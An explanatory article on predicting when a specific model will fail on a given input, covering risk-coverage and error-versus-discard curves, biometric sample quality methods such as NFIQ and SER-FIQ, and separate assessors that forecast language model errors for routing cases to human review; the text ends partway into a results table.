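# Predicting When a Particular Model Will Fail on a Given Input, and Using the Prediction to Route Cases to Human Review

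## What it means to predict failure on a single input

Predicting failure on a single input means estimating how likely a particular model is to get that input wrong, before anyone relies on the result. A model may be right 90% of the time in testing, but users can't tell from that figure which answers to distrust. With an estimate for each case, an organisation can send the doubtful ones to a person and let the model handle the rest. Specialists in biometrics, the automated recognition of people from faces, fingerprints and the like, have made such estimates for decades and call them sample quality. Language model researchers make them too, and mostly call them confidence.

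Suppose a webcam at an airport takes a traveller's picture, and a face matcher compares it with the portrait from their visa application. If the traveller moved and the picture is blurred, the matcher may find too little similarity and reject a genuine match. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists blur, cropping, pose and exposure among the causes of false rejection in the slides *Face Standardization* (2020). A warning that this picture is likely to fail is useful while the traveller is still there. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, an ongoing public test of software that produces such warnings, says a low quality score can be used to prompt a new picture or a switch to another biometric, such as a fingerprint.

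Now suppose someone asks a language model in which year a small town's second railway station closed. The model confidently names a year, in the same wording whether or not its training data contained the fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, penalises wrong guesses for this reason and tests whether models decline to answer when they don't know the answer. The remedy is to withhold the answer or have a person look it up, since the question can't be retaken like a photograph.

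In both cases, the target model is the model whose failures someone wants to predict. Failure has to be defined beforehand. For the face matcher, a failure is a "no match" verdict on two images of the same person, and the matcher's false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons it wrongly rejects. For the language model, a failure is an answer that disagrees with a trusted reference answer. A reliability score is a number assigned to a single input, or to an input and its answer, that should rank cases by how likely the target model is to be right. Deferral means handing a case to a person or another system instead of acting on the model's output.

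Whether a model fails on an input depends on the model and, for language models, on the attempt. A photo that one matcher rejects may pass with another, and a language model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when the test required consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants of a prompt. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Predicting failure for a language model therefore usually means estimating a probability.

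### Coverage and risk

When a score decides which cases go to review, the results can be described by coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model handles without review, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of why neither figure is enough alone. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing the questions it answers, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

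Suppose a model processes 1,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong. With no review, coverage is 100% and risk is 10%. Now suppose every input gets a reliability score, and the 200 with the lowest scores go to a person. If those 200 contain 70 of the errors, the model keeps 800 cases with 30 errors, so coverage is 80% and risk is 30/800, or 3.75%.

A random score would not reduce risk. The 200 cases selected for review would contain about 20 errors, leaving about 80 in the other 800, which is still 10%. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors at the bottom, so after 100 reviews the model would handle the other 900 cases, 90% coverage, with no errors. The table adds two more settings for the same imaginary score, and the number of errors caught is again assumed.

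| Sent to review | Coverage | Errors caught | Errors left | Risk, example score | Risk, random score | Risk, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 45 | 55 | 6.1% | 10% | 0% |
| 200 | 80% | 70 | 30 | 3.75% | 10% | 0% |
| 500 | 50% | 90 | 10 | 2% | 10% | 0% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. If the score is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks. A random score gives a flat line at the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of identifying molecules. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the same method to cervical smears, keeping the most confident classifications, deferring the rest, and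 counting errors among those it kept.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates this area for a finite set of cases by sorting them from most to least confident, computing the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to the full set, and averaging those rates. For the 1,000 inputs, a random score has an expected area of 0.10. Even the perfect score has an area of about 0.005, because the 100 errors must be included as coverage rises from 90% to 100%.

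The reviewers' workload matters as well. Of the 200 cases they received, 70 were wrong and 130 were right, so 35% of their effort went to real errors. If the answers themselves do not change, the relation that Zhang and colleagues derive reduces to

risk = (r − (1 − c) × p) / c

where r is the error rate with no review, c is coverage, and p is the share of reviewed cases that were wrong. Here that is (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.35) / 0.80 = 0.0375. Review lowers risk only when p is greater than r, that is, when the reviewers' pile is richer in errors than the whole set was. The formula leaves open whether the reviewers put those errors right.

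### The biometric version of the curve

Biometrics researchers plot nearly the same curve and call it the error-versus-discard curve. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, trace it to Patrick Grother and Elham Tabassi, who introduced it in 2007 as the error-versus-reject curve. The horizontal axis shows the fraction discarded (one minus coverage), and the vertical axis usually shows the false non-match rate among what remains. For the 1,000 inputs, the error rate starts at 10% and falls to 3.75% at a discard fraction of 0.2.

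Some details differ because a matcher compares two images while a quality score describes one. The usual practice is to give each pair the lower of its two scores and discard the lowest-scoring pairs first, which mimics throwing out a bad image before any comparison. Schlett and colleagues also plot a theoretical best line, on which the error rate falls by exactly the fraction discarded. Real curves cannot quite reach it. If 100 of 1,000 cases are errors and a perfect score removes 50 of them, the line gives an error rate of 5%, but the other 50 errors are now among 950 cases, which makes 5.3%. At the far end, where few comparisons remain, a single error can raise the curve sharply.

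NIST applies the same logic to border photos. It sets the matching threshold so that a group of 15 accurate face matchers has a false non-match rate of 1%, discards the images that each quality algorithm scores lowest, and recomputes the rate. Discarding the worst 1% does not bring the rate to zero, as it ideally would, because some images that fail to match receive fairly good scores. The algorithms are better at finding the few least recognisable images than at finding the worst 5%. NIST distinguishes between calling a good image poor, which costs money (like the 130 needless reviews in the worked example), and calling a poor image good, which causes recognition errors later (like the 30 errors left in that example).

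The two fields differ most in how much deferral is tolerable. Schlett and colleagues remark that a biometric system which discarded 20% of its captured samples for poor quality would not be considered successful in operation. The worked example defers the same share. That rate might be acceptable in an office checking documents, but an airport could not operate with it, so the part of the curve that matters in biometrics is the first few per cent of discards.

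### Discrimination and calibration

A score can be good at discrimination, calibration, or both. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct cases above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score in the table has an AUROC of about 0.83, assuming its order within each band is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities of being right match the observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases marked 70% turn out right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups cases by stated probability, takes the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share actually right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

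*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score can be calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from errors. If every one of the 1,000 inputs gets a score of 90%, the score is perfectly calibrated, because the model is right on 900 of them. But the score is useless for choosing which cases to review, because all the cases tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

Measurements by Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* show both mismatches in a single model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on mathematics and asked it to state its confidence with each answer. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard school competition, it got 43% right while stating an average confidence of about 96%. Its calibration error was 0.498, but its AUROC was 0.877, so wrong answers tended to come with slightly lower stated confidence. On MATH500, an easier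 set, the calibration error was only 0.059, but the AUROC was 0.548, barely better than chance. Someone who checked only calibration would trust the confidence score more on MATH500, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones much better on AIME 2024.

Choosing the 200 lowest-scoring cases for review depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or compressing them all into the range from 0.95 to 1 while keeping their order, leaves both curves unchanged. Calibration matters when someone wants to read the score as a probability, for instance to review every case that is less than 90% likely to be right. Rescaling the scores against cases with known outcomes can often fix poor calibration, but no rescaling that keeps the order can improve a poor ranking.

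### Before or after the answer

Scores also differ in when they become available. A pre-answer score uses only the input and is available before the target model produces anything. A post-answer score is available after the model answers but before anyone acts on the answer, so it can also use the answer and any written reasoning. A biometric quality score is a pre-answer score. Grother describes the algorithm's task as predicting from one image how well it would match a second image that the algorithm never receives.

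For language models, Finlay and colleagues distinguish between scores computed before and after the model answers. A pre-answer score estimates the probability that the model will solve the question, averaged over all the answers it might give. A post-answer score estimates the probability that one particular answer is correct. If a model solves a question on six attempts out of ten, the ideal pre-answer score is 0.6 every time, so it cannot separate the six correct answers from the four incorrect ones. A post-answer score may be able to separate them because it can differ between attempts.

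Ni and colleagues measured the gap with probes, small classifiers trained on the target model's internal activations. The AUROC rose from 0.785 before the answer to 0.884 after it on mathematics, and from 0.650 to 0.725 on factual questions. They caution that the two probes also differed in their training targets, so the extra information may not account for the whole difference. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering. The later estimates were better in nearly all settings, though generally by a modest margin, and the gains were largest on mathematics.

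The earlier score takes far less time. In Ni and colleagues' timings on competition mathematics, it took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the later score was available only after the model finished its answer, which took one to four minutes. A system can therefore use the earlier score to send a case elsewhere before the model starts answering.

### Five ways to build a score

In biometrics, the relevant measure is utility, which is how well a sample supports correct recognition by an automated system. *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* (2021) distinguishes utility from the sample's faithfulness to its source. Outside prediction from past results trains a separate predictor on the target model's record of successes and failures. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes one version, in which the predictor receives a question and a model's name and outputs yes or no for whether that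 model will answer correctly. Human judgement relies on how good or how difficult an input looks to people. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (2025) even draws an error-versus-discard curve against human verdicts on ID photos, without using a face matcher. Thresholded confidence uses a number computed from the target model's output or internal activations and defers inputs that score below a cut-off. Self-knowledge involves asking the target model itself. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the prompt asks for a likelihood of success from 0 to 100% and forbids the model to start solving the problem.

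## Biometric quality as usefulness to a recognition system

A fingerprint can have clear ridges, little noise and good contrast and still be hard for a machine to match. Many matchers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and a clean print may contain too few of them. Tabassi and Grother (2008) give this example in *The last 1%*. They add that a picture of a face may look sharp to a person even though the recognition algorithm would do better with a slightly blurred one. They conclude that quality should mean usefulness to the automated system.

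This definition makes a quality score testable. An evaluator can run a matcher on thousands of pairs, count the failures and check whether low-scoring samples caused them. Human graders disagree with one another and are too slow for large collections such as NIST's fingerprint test archive, which already held about 68 million prints in 2004 (Tabassi, Wilson and Watson, *Fingerprint Image Quality*, 2004). The definition also doesn't favor one matching technology over another. A print with few minutiae deserves a low score only if the matcher uses minutiae, and some compare ridge patterns instead.

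The gains can be large for a small number of discards. When Tabassi and Grother removed the lowest-quality 1.65% of prints from an operational dataset, a commercial matcher's equal error rate fell from 0.47% to 0.24%. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.)

### Character, fidelity and utility

The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-1, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 1* (third edition, 2024), distinguishes three aspects of quality, which Wayman (2025) defines in *Reconciling Differing Concepts of Biometric Image Quality*, following the standard. Character covers the attributes of the body part itself that nobody can control during capture. Fidelity is the degree to which a sample represents its source. Utility is the sample's usefulness to a recognition system. A scarred fingertip can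 lower utility through poor character, and heavy compression of an image of a healthy fingertip can lower it through poor fidelity.

The right response to a low score depends on its cause. If a traveller looked away from the camera, a new picture will help. If a fingertip has a scar, a new print will probably be no better than the first, and the operator may need a different capture device or extra processing. A single utility score does not distinguish these cases. NIST therefore also tests software that reports specific defects, such as poor focus or a turned head, so that the photographer knows what to change.

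The standard requires a quality score to predict error rates, such as the false match and false non-match rates. Wayman quotes a condition on this requirement, that the comparisons must use reference samples collected under stated policies. The 2024 edition added methods for testing quality algorithms, including error-versus-discard curves. As late as April 2019, *Face Recognition Quality Assessment* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported that no standard existed for assessing face image quality and that nobody was evaluating the automated algorithms. Fingerprint researchers had started this work 15 years earlier.

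### Turning match scores into labels

In 2004, Tabassi, Wilson and Watson defined fingerprint quality as a prediction of matcher performance, made before the matcher runs. To their knowledge, nobody had publicly defined it that way before. Their software, NIST Fingerprint Image Quality (NFIQ), learned from examples, so each training print needed a label that reflected how well matchers handled it. They derived the label from two kinds of match score. A genuine score comes from comparing two prints of the same finger, and an impostor score comes from comparing prints of different people. The label starts from this quantity:

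z = (genuine score − mean impostor score) / standard deviation of impostor scores

Suppose a matcher gives two prints of Anna's finger a score of 62. Against the prints of five strangers, her print scores 17, 17, 20, 23 and 23. These impostor scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, so her own score is z = (62 − 20) / 3 = 14 standard deviations above the mean. Ben's print is smudged. It scores 23 against his own second print, and 14, 14, 20, 26 and 26 against the strangers. The mean is again 20, but the standard deviation is 6, so z = (23 − 20) / 6 = 0.5. Two strangers' prints score higher than Ben's second print, so the matcher would pick the wrong person.

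Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for the spread of the impostor scores. A genuine score of 32 would give Anna a z of 4 but Ben only 2, because high impostor scores are more common for his print.

Tabassi and Grother later described how to turn z into five levels. They count a print as a success if its genuine score is higher than every impostor score, and as a failure otherwise. A print is "poor" if its z is below that of every successful print, and "fair" if its z falls where successes and failures overlap. The three higher levels divide the remaining range at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the successful prints. If several matchers are available, they keep only the prints that all the matchers place in the same level. For the original NFIQ, the team set the boundaries by inspection and required three matchers to agree.

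The team tried to predict z from 11 measurements of each print, including the size of the usable area, the number of reliable minutiae and the share of the print in each of four grades of clarity. On one dataset, no measurement had a correlation with z above 0.391, and no regression model explained more than 30% of the variation. They gave up on predicting the exact value and trained a small neural network to choose one of the five levels.

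The levels still separated risky prints from safe ones. The table gives results for right index fingers from US border crossings, none of which the team used in training. Each matcher used one fixed threshold. Matcher F, unlike matcher A, was one of the three that supplied the training labels.

| NFIQ level | False non-matches, matcher F | False non-matches, matcher A | False matches, matcher F | False matches, matcher A |
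|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (excellent) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.37% | 1.70% |
| 2 (very good) | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.83% | 1.46% |
| 3 (good) | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.31% | 1.42% |
| 4 (fair) | 5.0% | 16.8% | 2.16% | 0.96% |
| 5 (poor) | 7.4% | 38.0% | 4.77% | 0.81% |

False non-matches become more frequent from level 1 to level 5 with both matchers, but a level 5 print fails about five times as often with matcher A as with matcher F. A quality level therefore ranks prints by risk but does not give the probability of an error. Levels 4 and 5 together made up only about 4% of the right index prints, few enough to retake.

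### One label for two images

If a sharp print and a smudged print of the same finger match badly, the low z describes the pair and doesn't show which print caused it. Tabassi, Wilson and Watson gave both prints the same label, so the better print in a pair of unequal quality was mislabeled.

They reduced the damage by training twice. In the first round, every print counted equally. They then used the trained network to estimate each print's quality. In the second round, they gave the better print of each pair a weight of zero and the worse print a weight of one, or each a weight of one half if the estimates were equal. The correction relies on a network that learned from some wrong labels, so it works only if the first round already ranks most pairs correctly.

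In *FaceQnet*, Hernandez-Ortega, Galbally and colleagues (2019) tackled the same problem for faces by making sure that one image in each comparison was of high quality. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for passport photos, such as for pose and lighting. They reasoned that if one image complies perfectly with those rules, a low match score must be due to the other image. From photos of 300 celebrities, they used software to select the most ICAO-compliant picture of each person. FaceNet, a face recognition network, then compared that picture with the person's other pictures. Each similarity score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, became the label for the other picture.

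To build the predictor, they took a second network already trained to recognise faces, replaced its final layer with two new layers and trained only those two on the labels. The resulting model, FaceQnet, takes a single picture and returns a score. They tested it with Face++, a commercial matcher they had not used in training. On two datasets, they divided the pictures into thirds by FaceQnet score, and error rates fell from the lowest-scoring third to the highest.

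Two weaknesses remain. The most compliant picture in a set of celebrity photos from the web may still be far from a passport portrait, in which case the label given to another image again reflects that picture's faults. Dividing a dataset into thirds is also a lenient test, because no border agency could discard a third of its pictures.

### Scores from the matcher's own behaviour

Another option is to do without match labels. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, object to labels from pairs for the reason above, and to labels from people because people may not know what a particular matcher needs. Their method measures how stable the matcher's representation of an image is. A modern face matcher converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 or 512 in the two matchers they used), and decides whether two pictures show the same person by comparing their embeddings.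 SER-FIQ computes the embedding of one picture 100 times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, a technique called dropout. If the 100 embeddings nearly coincide, the picture gets a high score. The formula is

q = 2 / (1 + e^D)

where D is roughly the average distance between two of the embeddings. If all 100 are identical, D is 0 and q is 1. An average distance of 0.5 gives a q of about 0.76, and a distance of 2 gives about 0.24.

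Developers train face matchers to give one person nearly the same embedding despite changes in pose or lighting, so an embedding that changes a lot under dropout probably rests on weak evidence. This inference is plausible but indirect, since dropout disturbs the network, whereas real failures arise when the matcher receives a different photograph. Terhörst and colleagues compared SER-FIQ with six other methods on two datasets of uncontrolled photos. The version that used the deployed matcher's own network did best by a wide margin. If the matcher was trained with dropout, the method needs no further training. For other matchers, developers can add a small network on top.

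Repeating the calculation takes time. *FROQ* (Babnik, Jain and colleagues, 2025) obtains a score from a single pass through the matcher by reading its intermediate layers, the stages between the picture and the embedding. Matchers learn mostly from medium- and high-quality pictures, so their layers should respond more strongly to such pictures. FROQ measures the overall size of the response in a few chosen layers and averages the results.

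To choose the layers, Babnik and colleagues use 500 calibration pictures, a third of which they deliberately degrade. They give each picture a provisional quality label by flipping it, adding slight noise or blacking out small squares, and measuring how much the embedding changes. They then search for the combination of layers whose response ranks the pictures most nearly as those labels do. The search takes less than five minutes for each matcher and selects four or five layers. Without the degraded pictures, the results were much worse. Like SER-FIQ, FROQ therefore bases its quality estimates on the stability of embeddings, and recognition errors are used only to test it.

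### How close the scores come to the ideal

Researchers usually compare these methods by the partial area under the error-versus-discard curve. They measure the area up to a chosen discard fraction, often 20%, and a smaller area is better. If the false non-match rate starts at 5% and discarding images doesn't change it, the area up to 20% is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The region under the theoretical best line is a triangle with an area of 0.05² / 2 = 0.00125.

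From these two values, we can calculate how much of the gap between a useless score and an ideal one a method closes. Schlett and colleagues tested five methods on two sets of web photos with this starting error and discard limit. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has ordinary-sized pictures, the best method closed about 59% of the gap and SER-FIQ, the worst, about 23%. On TinyFace, whose pictures average only about 31 pixels across, the best method closed about 33%, and SER-FIQ nearly matched it. A method's result therefore depends heavily on the kind of pictures it receives.

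Babnik and colleagues compared FROQ with ten other methods on eight datasets and four matchers. They divided each area by the starting error, so a value of 1 means no improvement. The table gives the averages for one matcher, AdaFace, and the time each method takes per picture. CR-FIQA and eDifFIQA(L) are networks trained specifically to estimate quality.

| Method | Relative area (1 = no improvement) | Time per picture |
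|---|---|---|
| SER-FIQ | 0.819 | 118 ms |
| FROQ | 0.788 | 11 ms |
| CR-FIQA | 0.766 | 9 ms |
| eDifFIQA(L) | 0.758 | 10 ms |

FROQ is about ten times as fast as SER-FIQ and somewhat more accurate, but it does not match the best trained networks. All four methods perform similarly and fall far short of an ideal score, which would have a relative area of 0.125 with a starting error of 5%.

Test settings can reverse such rankings. Schlett and colleagues ranked their five methods on each dataset under 200 combinations of starting error and discard limit. On TinyFace, one method, PCNet, came first under one combination and last under another. The rankings varied most when the discard limit was low. To check whether this was peculiar to their data, they created artificial scores with a known order for 500,000 imaginary pairs. Some settings still put the best score last. They recommend higher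 discard limits, provided the limits are realistic for a working system. Rankings are therefore least reliable for airports, which can discard only a few per cent of their pictures.

Storing the scores can also distort the results. The standard's data format requires whole numbers from 0 to 100, so developers have to convert their raw scores. Schlett and colleagues tried a conversion that assigns an equal number of calibration pictures to each value. When they calibrated it on one dataset and applied it to the other, the area between the curves before and after conversion averaged about 25% of the original partial area. When they calibrated it on the same dataset, it was 2% to 3%. The conversion uses many of its values to distinguish among good pictures, leaving fewer for the bad ones, where a system that discards pictures needs fine distinctions.

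NIST's border-photo test reports the error rate that remains after a fixed share of pictures is discarded, rather than the partial area. Before any discards, the error rate is 1% across the 15 matchers. The main test compares webcam pictures taken on arrival with visa-style portraits and discards the worst 1% or 5% of the webcam pictures. A second test compares kiosk pictures, many of them very poor, with the arrival pictures and discards 20%.

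The leaders differ between these settings. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reported that the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD had the lowest error rate after a 1% discard, the company Daon led after a 5% discard, and Pixel Solutions led on kiosk pictures. Progress has been slow, since algorithms submitted in 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories. Even the lowest error rate after a 1% discard was above the ideal of zero.

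Fingerprint quality scores had a similar shortfall in 2008. Tabassi and Grother tested three fingerprint quality algorithms and found that rejecting 20% of the samples cut the false non-match rate by only about half. With NFIQ, most of that reduction came from rejecting the first 5%.

Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because fifteen matchers may fail on different pictures, and no single ranking would then suit all of them perfectly. Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013), in *On the existence of face quality measures*, estimated the best result any quality measure could achieve for a given algorithm and dataset. They judged 12 common measures against that limit, which is a more realistic benchmark than zero.

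### Whether quality belongs to pairs of images

Two pictures of the same person may fail to match each other even though each easily matches other pictures of that person, so a picture's quality can depend on which picture it is compared with. Wayman credits P. Jonathon Phillips of NIST with the slogan "Quality comes in pairs", and argues that the quality standards should provide for mutual comparisons wherever a system already holds both images.

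Evidence from face recognition partly supports this objection. In *Approaches to Facial Image Quality*, Halfen, Rajaraman and Wayman studied 20,000 comparisons of the same person and 200,000 comparisons of different people for the US Department of Homeland Security. Each image came with 12 measurements, such as head angle and the distance between the eyes. They combined the two images' values by taking the lower, the higher, the average or the difference, and also tried using only the new image. Using the new image alone was not the best choice, and the best combination depended on the measurement and on which error they wanted to predict. In *FRVT 2006*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2010) found that the density of edges in a picture could move the estimated probability of a correct match from about 0.15 to 0.85, but the effect varied between algorithms and between indoor and outdoor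 settings.

For fingerprints, the evidence favours single-image scores. Tabassi and Grother combined the NFIQ values of two prints by taking the lower one, the average or the geometric mean, and all three predicted errors about equally well. The difference between the two values did not predict errors, so the prints did not need to be similar in quality, and one bad print was enough to cause an error. Halfen and colleagues doubt that similarity is equally unimportant for measurements like head angle, because two photos of faces turned the same way may match well even if both are far from frontal.

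The standard for face images, ISO/IEC 29794-5, answers the objection by fixing the second image. As Wayman quotes it, a score for one picture predicts the match result because it "implicitly assumes" a comparison with a standard portrait. FaceQnet's labels rest on the same assumption, and it fits NIST's main test, which compares every webcam picture with a visa-style portrait. Another reason to accept it is practical, since an operator enrolling someone must decide whether to keep the first sample before a second is available. Tabassi and Grother add that a score with unrestricted use of both samples would amount to a perfect imitation of the matcher.

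The assumption holds for a border agency that controls its portraits. It is much weaker for the office where Halfen and colleagues worked, which receives face images from other agencies and generally cannot discard any. That office planned to use quality measurements to weight comparisons when combining several, and both images are available for this purpose. ISO/IEC's 2024 edition includes a clause on pairwise quality for applications in which nothing can be assumed about either image.

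### False matches

Nearly all of this work predicts false non-matches rather than false matches, in which a system accepts the wrong person. Halfen and colleagues quote NIST's 2019 explanation that false matches should arise only when two people's faces are similar, and that a score for one picture contains no information about the other person. NIST therefore asked developers to predict false non-matches.

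The explanation assumes that poor images do not produce high impostor scores, but the NFIQ results contradict this for some matchers. In the fingerprint table above, matcher F's false match rate rises from 0.37% at quality level 1 to 4.77% at level 5, while matcher A's falls by about half. Tabassi and Grother warn that where low quality makes false matches more likely, an impostor could improve their chances by deliberately presenting a bad sample.

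The 2024 edition of the ISO/IEC standard includes a method for plotting false matches against discards, but Wayman notes that the parts of the standard on faces and irises do not address how quality affects the false match rate. Some users care only about that rate. For example, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's 2010 rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs required a false match rate of 0.001 or lower and set no limit on false rejections.

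## Predicting a language model's failures from its past results

NFIQ, the fingerprint quality software, learned from thousands of match results which prints are hard to match. Researchers can similarly grade a language model's answers to thousands of questions, then train a separate program to predict, from a new question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) traces the idea to a 2022 paper that called such a program an assessor. Like a utility score for a fingerprint matcher, an assessor's score is available before the model answers and is based on that model's actual successes and failures.

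Advocates of assessors argue that predicting failures can matter more than reducing them. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary driving systems in *PredictaBoard*. The first always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The second makes fewer errors overall, but at random. The researchers judge the first system safer because a person can take over after dark.

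They also explain why the predictor should be separate from the model. People do only slightly better than guessing when they predict GPT-4's answers, and methods that measure a model's own uncertainty have to run the input through the model. An assessor doesn't need to run the model, and because it never reads the answer, a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead it. In a 2022 experiment, small assessors rejected almost half of the inputs that much larger models would have failed on, before those models ran.

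### Building an assessor

Let x stand for the features of an input, and let v be 1 if the target model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. An assessor is a function a that turns x into a number between 0 and 1, with the aim that

a(x) ≈ P(v = 1 | x)

The developer starts with questions that have known answers and were not in the target model's training data. The target model answers them, and its answers are graded. Grading thousands of answers by hand is too slow, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, used two language models as graders. They dropped the questions on which the graders did not clearly agree, about 12% of the total. When they checked 100 of the gradings by hand, 98 were correct.

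Next, the developer turns each question into numbers. One common choice is an embedding like those that face matchers use, with similar numbers for similar texts. A simpler choice is to count how often each word occurs. The developer then splits the graded questions into three parts. On the training part, a classifier such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, adjusts its weights to minimise

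Σ ℓ(a(xᵢ), vᵢ)

where ℓ, the loss, is the penalty for predicting a(xᵢ) when the result was vᵢ. The validation part serves to choose between classifiers. The test part shows how well the chosen one predicts results on questions it has never met.

### How many questions the model can keep

*PredictaBoard* is a public benchmark for assessors. It contains the graded answers of 41 language models to MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. It also has results for 38 of the models on the 5,761 reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Hard. Developers train an assessor on part of MMLU-Pro and test it on the rest, then on BIG-Bench Hard to see whether it works on unfamiliar tasks. The assessor may use the target model's internal activations on the question but not the model's answer.

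The benchmark ranks pairs, each made up of a language model and an assessor. If it ranked assessors alone, an assessor could score perfectly by predicting the failures of a model that fails every question. The main measure is the largest share of questions the model can keep (coverage) while its error rate on them (risk) stays within a set tolerance of 5%, 10% or 20%. For the 1,000 inputs in the opening example, this share is 100% at a tolerance of 10% and between 80% and 90% at a tolerance of 5%.

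A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on how often the target model is right. Always predicting the model's average accuracy is useless for choosing cases, yet it gets a score of 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that this constant prediction gets 0 and a perfect assessor gets 1.

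Combining four kinds of text features with three classifiers for each model gave 492 model-assessor pairs. Most of the assessors were close to useless, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairs still kept a good share of the questions, but this target was easy because the most accurate model was already right 75% of the time. The share fell sharply at 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every assessor at stricter tolerances.

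This fall happened because the assessors could not find enough of the errors, not because of the target model's accuracy. With a model that is right 75% of the time, a perfect assessor would keep about 94% of the questions at a tolerance of 20%, 83% at 10% and 79% at 5%. Results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, and the pairs that did best there were not the ones that did best on MMLU-Pro.

The mistakes of one of the best assessors, built for a version of GPT-4o, suggest what it had learned. The questions it wrongly predicted the model would fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. In one, a Detroit shopkeeper carries his weekly takings into Canada without reporting them. The assessor estimated a 35% chance that GPT-4o would answer correctly, and it did. The failures the assessor missed were mostly on short questions that looked straightforward. Pacchiardi and colleagues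 attribute these errors to the language model, since the assessor's estimates seem reasonable. For routing, though, missed failures do more harm than false alarms, because the wrong answers would never reach a reviewer.

### Rating what a question demands

An embedding records what a question is about, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with ratings of what a question demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales they wrote, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means about a tenth as many people could answer the question. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other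 minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection called ADeLe. Its ratings agreed well with those that human raters reached after discussion. Fifteen language models then answered all the questions.

The same scales describe the models. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. In simplified form, its chance of success at demand level d is

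P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − ability)))

where k sets how steeply success falls. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If k were 1.5, its chance would be about 88% at level 3 and 26% at level 5.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a problem's demand profile gives a rough forecast that people can understand. One small reasoning model scores between 4.2 and 4.5 for ability in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. It gets 13.3% right on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demand levels around 4 and sometimes 5.

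For individual questions, Zhou and colleagues use an assessor instead of this comparison. It takes the 18 demand ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success. They train a separate assessor on each target model's results, so it learns that model's strengths and doesn't need the ability figures. They compared it with an assessor based on simple word embeddings and with a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that takes the question text as input. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 target models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The figures come from the preprint of the same work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

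| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
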